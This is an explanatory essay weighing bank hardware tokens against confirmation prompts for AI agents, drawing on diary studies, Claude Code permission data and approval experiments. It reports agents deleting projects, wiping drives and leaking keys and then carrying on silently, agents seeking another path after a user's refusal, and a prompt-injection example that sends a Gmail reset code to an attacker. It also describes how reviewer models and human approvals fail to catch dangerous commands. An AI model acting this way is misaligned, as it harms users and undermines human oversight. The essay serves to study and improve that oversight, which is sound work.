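# Bank hardware tokens and the confirmation of high-stakes AI agent actions through a second channel

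## The two kinds of confirmation and the argument that links them

A confirmation is a step in which a person approves an action before a computer system carries it out. Banks have long required one for many online payments, and some gave their customers a hardware token for the purpose. The token is a small device, separate from the computer or phone used for banking, that produces one-time codes. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, now build confirmations into their products so that the user can stop a payment, a deletion or a message before it goes through. Whether bank customers' experience is a good guide for designers of agents depends on how similar the two steps are, and they differ in more than the hardware.

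### A code for the bank, a tap for the agent

Suppose an HSBC customer in Hong Kong wants to send money to someone she has never paid before. She fills in the transfer on the bank's website and reaches a "Verify" page, where she must enter a code. HSBC's *PIN-Protected Security Device*, a help page for customers, gives the remaining steps. She holds down the green button on her token for two seconds and enters the PIN she chose for it. She presses the yellow button until a dash appears, then copies the payee's account number from the website into the token, or just the last eight digits if the number is longer. She presses the yellow button again, and the token shows a six-digit code, which she types into the website.

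Those six digits are a one-time code, which the token computes from a secret and a changing input and which is valid only once or for a short time. Some banks issue card readers instead. The customer inserts her bank card, enters the card's PIN and a number from the website, and types the resulting code into the website. NatWest's *What is a card-reader and how do I use one?* lists uses for the reader, including adding a new payee, making a first online payment, changing a standing order and setting a new phone number or password.

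Suppose a user has connected ChatGPT to his other accounts and tells it to settle a bill. The agent finds the invoice, prepares the payment and stops. A card appears on the screen with the name of the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the user can deny the request, allow it once or, with some accounts, choose "Always allow", which lets supported actions run without further prompts. OpenAI withholds this option for actions that need additional safety review. The user taps "Allow once" and the agent continues.

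In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, buy things with the user's card. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents this check as required for every purchase. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Wallet was first available to US Pro subscribers, and OpenAI extended it to US Plus subscribers on 2 December (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

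### How an agent comes to ask

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes an AI agent as an AI capable of "autonomous reasoning and multistep actions", and begins with a user who tells one to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. Finding and buying work in much the same way inside the agent. Its AI model only produces output such as text, so to act, it writes a tool call, a structured message specifying a function for the surrounding software to run, such as loading a page, running a command or submitting an order. The software reads the message and, before running the function, can pause to show a person a confirmation prompt, which asks them to allow or deny the action.

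Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, halts in this way in its Manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent from January 2025, relied more on the model to ask. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the model asks the user in the conversation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In one example, after selecting a batch of emails, it writes, "I'm about to delete them. Should I proceed?" The difference matters for safety because a model that has to recognize when to ask can miss the occasion, while software that halts every tool call of a certain type does so whatever the model has concluded.

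Agents ask for confirmation partly because they make mistakes. In OpenAI's tests before Operator's release, the model emailed the wrong recipient and ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service. Agents also ask because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant and finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious website.

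A high-stakes action is hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a publication. Not all developers draw the line there. OpenAI comes close when it singles out actions that can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. For Operator, OpenAI ranked actions by how severe the possible harm was and how easily they could be reversed, and barred some tasks altogether, such as buying and selling stocks. The agent in Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* stops far more often, before anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes in an external system, so it prompts the user for a new calendar entry as well as for a bank transfer.

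The prompt can also reach the user through a second channel, which is a device or connection separate from the one on which the user or agent requested the action. Auth0, a company that provides login services for other companies' software, offers one for agents. Its *Asynchronous Authorization* describes how the agent's server sends Auth0 a request that identifies the user and can include the details of the transaction. Auth0 then sends a notification to the user's phone, such as "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp". The agent's server keeps checking for an answer and, once the user approves, receives the credentials it needs to complete the action. Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expects most agent purchases, at first, to involve a notification that the consumer must approve.

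The separation need not be physical. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accepts a second channel that ends on the same device as the first, provided that the device does not leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. HSBC's token, by contrast, is a separate device, but in the procedure above the customer herself copies digits to and from it.

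### Login, authorization and judgement

The word "confirm" covers three acts that are easy to run together.

At login, a person proves who she is. A one-time code helps because, according to NIST, it proves that she possesses and controls the device that produced it. To get such a code from HSBC's token, the customer enters her PIN and presses the green button. The token then displays six digits without her having to enter a payee.

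Authorization concerns a single transaction. The customer has already logged in, and the bank wants to confirm that she is making this payment to this account. *They brought in the horrible key ring thing!* (Krol, Philippou and colleagues, 2015) reports a summer 2014 survey of 11 popular UK banks, all of which required a step beyond login for a payment to someone new. Most asked for a one-time code for the specific transaction, amount or payee. NatWest's *Why do I need to use my card-reader* likens the step to "giving us your electronic signature".

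Banks themselves blur the two kinds of confirmation. On its page *What is Secure Key?*, HSBC tells customers in Egypt that they must enter a code again for every transfer because the code "helps us validate your identity". That wording describes a login, although the same page calls the procedure Transaction Data Signing. This overlap makes the evidence from banks harder to use. In 2014 some UK banks required a token for login as well as for payments, so a customer who resented her token may have resented having to fetch it just to look at her balance. An agent's confirmation prompt doesn't create that problem, because it appears after the user has logged in and set the agent to work.

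Judgement concerns whether the action is wise, which no code can confirm. A customer tricked into paying a false invoice presses the same buttons as any other customer and gets an equally valid code. The bank leaves the judgement to her, which is reasonable enough when she has chosen the payee and typed in the amount herself.

The agent's user, by contrast, did not compose the payment. The agent did, possibly from an invoice that someone had tampered with, and the prompt may be the first time the user sees the details. When he taps "Allow once", the doubt is about the agent rather than his identity, and he can resolve it only by reading. A bank's code lets the bank check its customer, while a confirmation prompt lets the customer check his own software. ChatGPT Wallet combines the two, with a face scan to establish who is approving and a list of items for him to judge. The phone can tell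 whether the face is the right one, but it has no comparable test of whether he looked at the total.

### The argument in four premises

The inference from bank tokens to agent prompts runs as follows.

1. The steps that hardware tokens require burdened bank customers enough to change how they banked.
2. Confirmation prompts burden the users of AI agents in the same way.
3. Agents should therefore ask seldom, and only about high-stakes actions, and people who seldom get a prompt will read it.
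4. A confirmation on a second channel then protects the user as a bank's confirmation protects its customer.

The first premise, a claim about the past, rests largely on a study by Krol and colleagues, who interviewed 21 customers of UK banks and had most of them keep a diary of each time they logged in or authorized a payment. "Burden" here means workload, which is the time, mental effort and physical effort that a step requires of the person performing it. The banks' own records would support the premise if customers logged in less often or closed their accounts once they had to use a token, and would refute it if customers carried on as before. Banks have treated such records as commercially sensitive, so researchers turned to interviews and diaries.

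The second premise extends the argument to agents, and it requires the two burdens to be similar in kind as well as size. Bank customers have to carry a token, find it and copy digits from it, while a prompt takes a tap and, if the user is conscientious, some reading. Measurements of workload for both tokens and prompts would support the premise if users put off or avoided prompts as bank customers avoided tokens, and would defeat it if users simply approved and moved on. In the second case, there might still be good reason to ask rarely, but it would be that users approve carelessly, and the evidence from banks would add little.

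The third premise combines a recommendation to reserve confirmation for high-stakes actions with a prediction that people with fewer prompts to answer will give each one more attention. Krol and colleagues had already suggested that banks could restrict tokens to setting up payments above a certain threshold. Agent developers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI offers a setting that approves low-risk actions automatically, and Auth0 describes agents that seek consent for sensitive actions "only when necessary". Interactive sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code now start by default in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. These measures all reduce the user's workload, but they don't guarantee that the user will give the remaining prompts more attention. Even if the prediction failed, the recommendation could still be sensible for convenience alone.

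Testing the prediction takes two measures. The approval rate is the share of all confirmation prompts that users allow. By itself it is a poor measure of attention, because most requests are harmless and even a careful reader would allow nearly all of them. The detection rate is the share of dangerous or altered requests that users refuse. An experiment could measure it by planting such requests among ordinary ones. A detection rate that rose as prompts became rarer would support the prediction, and one that stayed flat would refute it.

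The fourth premise requires one confirmation step to provide two safeguards. A bank's code keeps out a thief who has the customer's password but not her token, even if she never thinks about what she is signing. An agent's confirmation protects its user equally well only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce a valid approval without him, and if he rejects bad requests that reach his phone. The second condition depends on the user's judgement, which the bank's code does not depend on. Trials with hijacked agents and altered payments would support the premise if forged approvals failed and users refused the altered requests, and would refute it if either safeguard failed.

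## What tokens cost bank customers, and whether agent prompts cost the same

The evidence that hardware tokens changed how people banked comes mostly from a few dozen people who described their own habits to researchers. Many found tokens tiresome, and a few made an effort to avoid them. Whether agents' confirmation prompts have similar effects depends more on how often the prompts appear and what the user can do to stop them than on how annoying a single prompt is.

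### Twenty-one customers and ninety diary entries

Krol and colleagues did their fieldwork in August 2014. They chose 21 participants from 66 volunteers to cover every way of getting one-time codes then common in the UK: HSBC's token (which the bank calls Secure Key), card readers, text messages, phone apps and phone calls. Sixteen of the 21 had accounts with more than one bank, so they could compare what different banks required of them.

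Seventeen of them kept the diary, for 11 days on average. Each time, they noted what they had to enter and anything that went wrong, and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. They made 90 entries, 30 of which involved a one-time code. Something went wrong in 12 entries (13.3%). Five of these problems were typing mistakes, and two were mislaid tokens.

Participants were less satisfied when they had to generate a code and when they had to enter more pieces of information. A typical entry involved two or three pieces, and the longest took five, for example a surname, an account number, the last four digits of a card, the token's PIN and the code. The correlation between the number of pieces and satisfaction was -0.48, where 0 would mean no relation and -1 a perfect inverse one. Because a code is one more thing to type and often requires a PIN first, the diaries don't show how much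 of the dissatisfaction came from the token itself and how much from the typing.

How often customers have to use a token may affect how much it bothers them. Diary entries for banks that issued card readers got better ratings than entries for HSBC and First Direct, which issued Secure Key. All the card-reader banks offered some way to log in without the reader, while HSBC and First Direct required a one-time code at every login. A card reader is more awkward to use, since the customer has to insert a bank card, so the better ratings may reflect how rarely customers needed it. They may also reflect other differences between the banks' websites.

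In the interviews, participants' comments about tokens were mostly negative. Only four of 20 called theirs easy to use, portable or easy to fit into everyday life, and seven complained about having to remember to bring it with them. One participant kept losing card readers, ordering new ones and then finding the old ones, and owned about ten. Another had stopped checking their balance at work because taking out "this calculator thing" made it obvious to colleagues that they weren't working. Three said they had changed banks or logged in less often because of the token. However, five thought a bank was more secure because it asked for the token more often.

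Three out of 21 is weak support for a premise. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of bank customers, which they weren't, the true share of people who changed their habits could lie anywhere from about 5% to 35%. Krol and colleagues point out that their participants were well educated (17 had a university degree) and fairly young, so older customers may have had a harder time. The study's significance tests compared diary entries rather than people. One person could contribute a single entry and another 15, so a few people with strong opinions could have swayed the averages.

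Two gaps matter more for a comparison with agents. The researchers asked how satisfied people were but didn't use a standard workload scale, so the workload of using a token can't be compared numerically with that of confirmation prompts. They also didn't check whether customers who copied a payee's account number into their token noticed whose account it was.

### Tokens in the laboratory and at work

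Laboratory findings are less negative. Krol and colleagues summarize two studies by Weir and colleagues. In the first, from 2008, 50 people tried three tokens, activated by a push button, a card or a PIN. They preferred whichever they found most convenient, largely regardless of how secure they thought it was. In the second, from 2010, 141 people compared a password with one-time codes from a token or a text message. Their willingness to use a method depended on familiarity rather than on how usable they found it. Roy (2013), in *Usability Engineering for Code-based Multi-factor Authentication*, tested a bank card that generates codes itself, and participants rated it acceptably usable. Lloyds Banking Group and Visa Europe supported that research.

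These results are more consistent with the diaries than they seem. Krol's participants complained about having to go home for the token, replace it or explain it to a colleague. Participants in a laboratory experiment with a prototype already have the token in hand, so they don't face these problems. The laboratory studies suggest that pressing the buttons is the smaller part of the burden.

A second diary study, *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014), had 23 NIST employees record every login, badge check and similar step at work for one day. They recorded 528 steps, about 23 per person, and 9.1% involved a problem. Average frustration rose with the number of items a step required, from 1.58 out of 5 for one item to 2.36 for four. These ratings are rough because the form labelled the middle of the scale "Neutral", while some participants used the numbers to show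 how strong their frustration was. The increase is still consistent with the banking diaries.

NIST's staff needed a token mainly to connect from outside the office. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014), which draws on the same diaries and interviews, reports that some found the display too small and struggled with a code that changed every 60 seconds. The code could expire while the system was still processing it, and then they had to start again. Timing only the login screen would miss most of the disruption described by one employee, who left to fetch the token from a bag, got into a conversation in the hallway, and came back with a hazier idea of the message that had seemed so clear a few minutes earlier.

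The staff changed their habits too. One worked from home less because of the token login, and two others avoided travelling for the same reason. Some checked their email less often when they were away. This is the behaviour the first premise describes, in a different group and country, but the support isn't fully independent because Krol and Sasse worked on both studies.

### The revolt against Secure Key

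CU Times reported that HSBC customers started a Facebook group in 2011 called "Scrap the HSBC Secure Key", where one man predicted he would have to put five such devices on his keyring if other banks followed. HSBC said it didn't plan to back down.

Kukiewicz (2011), in *Anger grows over HSBC's online banking 'Secure Key'*, lists customers' complaints that the device needed its own PIN instead of the bank card's, broke easily when carried around, and was compulsory for every login. A customer whose key broke had no other way into her account online, and by some reports replacements were slow to arrive. Kukiewicz contrasts HSBC with Barclays and Nationwide, which had introduced a second check without infuriating their customers.

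Some customers talked of leaving. On the MoneySavingExpert forum, denthomp (2011, *HSBC to issue security tokens to its customers*) posted a letter to the bank from a customer of about 25 years. The writer had phoned to ask for an exemption, apparently learned there was none, and expected to stop using HSBC's services. Only HSBC could say how many customers left.

The protest fits the suspicion that customers mainly resented using the token to log in. The 2014 interviews also suggest this. Eight participants called the extra step irritating or inconvenient, and only one of them used the token to make bank transfers. Few complaints are about transfers alone, which are a closer parallel to an agent's prompt than logins are.

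Some of the anger may also have been ordinary dislike of a new routine, as the finding about familiarity suggests. In a later thread on the same forum, *HSBC - how to disable the digital key?*, a customer whom the bank had moved to the phone app wanted to go back to the "old & loved secure key device with buttons". This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that people can come to like a device they resented at first.

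### From the token to the phone

Many banks have now moved the token's function to a phone app. Nordea's business customers now log in and confirm payments with an app, according to the bank's *Card readers will be discontinued 30 November 2025*. Aruba Bank's *FAQ* gives 1 April 2026 as the date by which all its hardware tokens stop working. Its customers can scan a QR code with the bank's app or have the app generate a code. In the UK, HSBC's *Changes to digital banking* describes a similar scan that lets customers with the app version of Secure Key log on without generating a code.

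Banks are also replacing codes sent by text message. Gulf News' *UAE banks to end SMS OTPs for online card payments* reports that large banks in the Emirates told customers they would have to approve online card purchases in the bank's app from 6 January 2026. RinggitPlus' *AmBank Drops SMS OTP For Online Card Transactions From October* explains that AmBank in Malaysia replaced the code with a push notification on 1 October 2026. For the customer, this is very similar to what Auth0 offers for agents, since in both cases she approves a message that appears on her phone.

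Customers' workload is only one of the reasons banks give for the change. Coutts' *a new way to access our digital services* calls the app more convenient, but adds that card readers need replacing about every three years and can't be recycled. In New Zealand, BNZ dropped the NetGuard cards that customers had used since 2006 to prove who they were. The bank told RNZ (2025) that scammers had persuaded some customers to share the details of their cards.

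Hardware tokens are still in use. Nationwide's *Why you need a card reader* tells customers who approve payments by fingerprint or face in the app to keep their reader somewhere safe, in case the bank wants an extra check. first direct's *physical secure key* says the bank deactivates a customer's old key as soon as they activate the one in the app.

Many banks kept the confirmation step but made it easier by moving it to a device that people carry anyway. A customer with an app still has to approve her payment, but she no longer has to find a gadget or copy an account number into it. This history complicates the usual lesson for designers of agents, which is that burdensome confirmations should be rare. Agent prompts began with a tap on a screen, which banks have adopted only recently. If most of the token's burden came from carrying it and copying numbers into it, agent prompts impose little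 of that burden.

### One code in six days

Seventeen people kept diaries for 11 days and generated 30 one-time codes in that time, about one code per person every six days. That count includes login codes and codes that came by text message or app, so payments confirmed with a hardware token must have been even rarer.

Programmers who use agents face far more prompts than bank customers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that permission prompts require them to make "dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of prompts in a single session. These are loose descriptions rather than measurements, and they concern programming, where an agent may run a command every few seconds.

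An agent that asks only about consequential actions is more like the bank. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports an average of 0.75 prompts per task over 97 harmless tasks, with a program standing in for the person who approves. Averages for different groups of tasks ranged from 0.3 to 1.6.

| Step | Times a day per person | Compared with a bank code |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code from a UK bank, 2014 (Krol and colleagues) | 0.16 | 1 |
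| Prompt for consequential actions only, one task a day (*Approve What, Exactly?*) | 0.75 | about 5 times as often |
| The same, ten tasks a day | 7.5 | about 47 times |
| Login or similar check at NIST (Steves and colleagues) | 23 | about 140 times |
| Programming agent's prompt, at 24 a day (Anthropic) | 24 | about 150 times |
| Programming agent's prompt, at 200 a day | 200 | about 1,250 times |

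The last two rows use 24 for "dozens" and 200 for "hundreds", the least each word can mean. The exact values matter little because the gap is so wide. Even someone who gives an agent one errand a day, and whose agent asks only when something is at stake, would confirm about five times as often as the bank customers did.

Using a token therefore takes longer than answering a prompt, but prompts are so much more frequent that they can take more time in total. Suppose that finding the token and copying the code takes two minutes. Spread over six days, that is about 20 seconds a day. A programmer who spends two seconds on each of 24 prompts a day has already used 48 seconds. Tapping through 200 prompts a day is tolerable, but if he reads each one properly, for 15 seconds, 24 prompts take six minutes and 200 take 50. These durations are assumptions, but only unusual ones would reverse the result.

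Measuring only the time a confirmation takes also leaves out the interruption. Sasse and colleagues modelled a login with a username and password at about 10 seconds, and at about 4 with a program that fills in the password. They thought the six seconds saved mattered less than the reduced disruption to whatever the person had been doing. A prompt on the screen where the user is already working disrupts him less than fetching a token from a bag in the next room. But an agent works while its user does something else, so a prompt may disrupt him more than the time needed to tap it would suggest.

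The NIST diaries suggest that even an effort this small can, when repeated, become a burden like the token's. NIST's computers locked after 15 minutes without activity. Unlocking them was quick, but employees named having to do it repeatedly as one of their main annoyances. Steves and colleagues concluded that many easy steps cause the same friction as a few demanding ones. They add that people have limited patience for security, and that dozens of small tasks can use it up in a day.

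The second premise has some support, because evidence that predates AI agents shows that frequent small confirmations can wear people down. But that evidence comes from locked office computers, not bank tokens, and remembering and typing a password takes more effort than a tap. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of the literature and of five commercial agents, warns of a high risk of fatigue because those agents rely so heavily on their users to enforce permissions. It infers the risk from earlier research on warnings and privacy choices.

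There is some indication of how much work people lose to prompts. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode, which spares them most prompts, users of the mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. Customers who choose such a mode may differ in other ways, such as how much of their work they hand to the agent in the first place, so we can't attribute the whole difference to prompts.

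### Leaving the bank and switching off the prompt

How people respond to an unwelcome step depends on their alternatives. HSBC wouldn't let denthomp opt out, so denthomp could only use the token or use the bank less. An agent's user can usually also keep the agent and switch off the prompts.

Claude Code lets users write an allow-rule, a setting that permits every command of a certain form from then on. Anthropic found that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent in practice. That is fair, because a Python program can delete a folder as easily as the shell can. Someone who writes such a rule to avoid approving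 harmless test scripts has also approved any other script the agent writes.

According to the same source, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is the weakest of these figures, since a single click is enough for a user to be counted. The 25% is a share of sessions, not users, so a minority of very active users could account for much of it.

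The share of users with an allow-rule was also growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Users may have been tiring of prompts faster than before, but the share would have grown even if they weren't, because a rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it.

Anthropic published all this to explain why it was replacing prompts with automatic review, and fatigue is the explanation that supports its case. But a programmer may have other reasons to bypass prompts. The agent may run on a disposable machine with nothing on it to lose, or he may have watched it run the same test 40 times and reasonably decided that the 41st didn't need his approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Standing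 permissions are just as ambiguous, because the settings file looks the same whether the programmer was worn out or had thought it over.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another path when a user turns down a request. A user who says no may therefore soon get a second prompt for a different command with the same purpose, whereas a bank customer who abandons a transfer isn't prompted again. This gives the agent's user one more reason to choose "always allow", which stops the prompts.

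Avoiding the friction also has different consequences for bank customers and agent users. A customer who logs in less often loses some convenience and may notice a fraudulent payment later, but any new payee she adds still needs a code. An agent's user who writes an allow-rule keeps all the convenience but removes the check, often for actions he hasn't thought of yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, observes that such choices relieve fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface", meaning the range of things the agent may do without asking. Too much friction therefore loses a bank business, while it makes an agent less safe without making the product look less popular.

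NIST's employees show that this has little to do with AI. Like the bank customers, they stayed away from a troublesome login when they could. But they met the screen lock many times a day and couldn't avoid it by staying away from their desks, so some found ways to keep it from appearing, as an allow-rule does with an agent's prompts. They moved the mouse to stop the computer from locking, or pressed "check mail" so that the session wouldn't time out, and they joked about installing software to jiggle the mouse. People seem to respond this way to frequent checks on work they can't put off, wherever a way round exists.

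In auto mode, Claude Code prompts the user only after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, although the agent may also ask for approval after a single block. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions contained a block of any kind. If that is typical, a user might go many sessions without such a prompt, and the gap between how often agents and banks prompt their users would shrink from a factor of hundreds to very little. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules until the user switches to another mode, so the commands they cover go through review like any others.

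### Damage with and without a prompt

The losses people suffer when they stop looking at prompts are harder to establish than the number of people who stop. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing the files on a user's computer. They left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Most reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest from forums, social media, blogs and a US database of security flaws. In total, 158 reports described harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

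The harm was often serious. Agents wiped whole drives, erased home directories and leaked passwords and keys. The damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether it was reversible. In one report, a man asked his agent in the programming tool Cursor to clean up duplicate files and turned off the tool's deletion protection so that it could. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

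The researchers then looked for causes and could assign several to a single report. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of prompts per session the user would otherwise have had to answer. In 31, the prompt showed a command from which the user couldn't tell what would happen to his files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. The agent's mistakes were a factor in 168 reports and failings of the surrounding software in 218, so an inattentive user was seldom the only cause.

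The 80 cases can't show that bypassing prompts is dangerous. They make up 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Even if bypassing had no effect on risk, one would expect to find it in about a quarter of the reports. The two figures come from different tools and periods, so nothing can be concluded from their similarity either. Measuring the risk would require a comparison with sessions in which nothing went wrong, which people don't report on GitHub. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost draft. The labelling adds some uncertainty, because the researchers classified 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label the full set, then reviewed and corrected its work.

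The reports do establish how the burden leads to harm. Some users turned off a check that interrupted them, carried on working, and later lost files that the check might have saved. Others kept the check on and answered it, but still lost files because the prompt contained too little information. The token studies have no equivalent of this second group. When a customer makes a mistake with her token, the bank rejects the code and she tries again, but a user who approves the wrong command gets no error message. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

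### How much of the first two premises holds

The first premise holds in a weaker form. Some customers did bank less or bank elsewhere because of a token, though the share is unknown, and some NIST employees worked remotely less often for a similar reason. People mostly resented devices they had to carry everywhere and use just to log in. The evidence doesn't show that requiring a code for an occasional large payment drove anyone away.

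The second premise, that prompts burden people "in the same way" as tokens, is wrong as stated. Most of the burden of a token comes from having to keep it at hand and copy digits correctly, and a prompt requires neither. But both interrupt a person who wants to get something done, and people who are interrupted often enough look for a way around it. The best evidence for this weaker claim comes from the screen locks at NIST and the settings files of Claude Code users, so it doesn't depend on evidence about bank tokens.

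A bank with an unpopular token could move the same check to the customer's phone and spare her most of the work. An agent's developer can't simplify the prompt in the same way, because it is already a tap. He can send fewer prompts or let users spend less time on each. Users already spend less time on their own. In an experiment by Anthropic, most testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

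## How often people approve agent actions without reading them

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called "old-backups". One user clicks "Allow" without reading the request. Another reads it, wrongly assumes the folder holds stale copies, and approves deleting the only good backup. A third knows what is in the folder and wants it deleted. The software records the same approval each time, so the record doesn't show who read the request or who understood what would be deleted.

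The right remedy depends on why someone approved an action. Someone who didn't read the prompt needs fewer prompts or another reviewer, while someone who read it and misunderstood needs a clearer prompt. Someone who knew what they were deleting needs no remedy. Any estimate of how often people approve actions without reading them has to separate these cases, and most of the available data can't be used to do that.

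### Reading without understanding

Agents' approval prompts often give even an attentive user little information about the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent doing something different from what they thought they had approved.

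Checking harder doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent that wrote short Python functions. Some of the functions contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch. In a billing task, for instance, the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The programmers handed in 43 of the 71 faulty functions with the error still in place.

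The programmers had done some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the check was generic, such as rerunning the example they already had or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, the programmer's own test exposed the error, but the programmer didn't understand the result. These numbers don't apply to permission prompts, because reviewing a finished function takes minutes and answering a prompt takes seconds. But people can evidently look at an agent's work and still let an error through, so we can't assume that everyone who missed a danger had left the prompt unread.

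People also disagree about what is dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers' agreement about the risk of 125 agent actions was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. So some approvals that look careless to a researcher will come from people who considered the action and judged the risk to be lower.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts and two of them are dangerous. The table shows what four imaginary users would score.

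| What the user does | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0% |
| Reads everything and refuses only the two dangerous requests | 99.8% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 97% | 3% on average |
| Refuses the two dangerous requests and 28 safe ones he doesn't want | 97% | 100% |

The approval rates of a user who reads every request perfectly and a user who never reads them differ by 0.2 percentage points. Even when two users have the same approval rate, one may catch every bad action and the other none.

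When dangerous prompts are rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often people refuse safe ones. If *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* is the share of those that the user detects and refuses, and *f* is the share of safe prompts that the user refuses, the approval rate is 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. With *p* at 0.2%, raising *d* from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas refusing one more safe prompt in every hundred lowers it by about one point.

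The best-known figures about agent prompts are hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, users who approve 97% refuse 15 times as many prompts as someone who refuses only the dangerous ones. Presumably they often refuse because they want the work done differently.

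The approval rate rose from 93% to 97% in five months, so the share of actions refused fell by more than half. Users may have become more careless, or newer models may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down in a way that would separate these explanations.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of prompts. Users are clearly willing to say no to an agent. However, a plan is a draft, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to get a better one. A plan also contains far more to disagree with than a single command. The gap is consistent with users reading plans more closely than prompts, but it would exist even if they read both with equal care.

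A high approval rate is compatible with close inspection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI model that examines each request by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to act outside the restricted area in which Codex may work freely. In internal use at OpenAI, this reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests, a larger share than Claude Code's users approve. Yet in artificial test cases, it refused about 90% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and about 90% of those that stemmed from prompt injection.

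The rate at which people accept an agent's suggestions is more informative when they reject many of them. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, studied 55 programming students using a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. The tool occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that made a counter go down when it should have gone up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with a keystroke also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73, partly because anyone who accepts everything accepts the wrong lines too. Students who waited longer before acting accepted somewhat fewer wrong lines, but that correlation was weaker, at -0.26.

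Timing clicks is therefore no substitute for planting something that a careful person would refuse.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

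Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a detection rate of 13.6%. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the low rate.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to the model that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. They refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110. That refusal rate, about 5%, is well below the testers' overall rate, so the commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too.

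The testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

The obvious explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Researchers had studied it in security warnings long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes some older work on prompts and warnings. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few people pay attention to, or understand, the permission screens for installing an app. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design.

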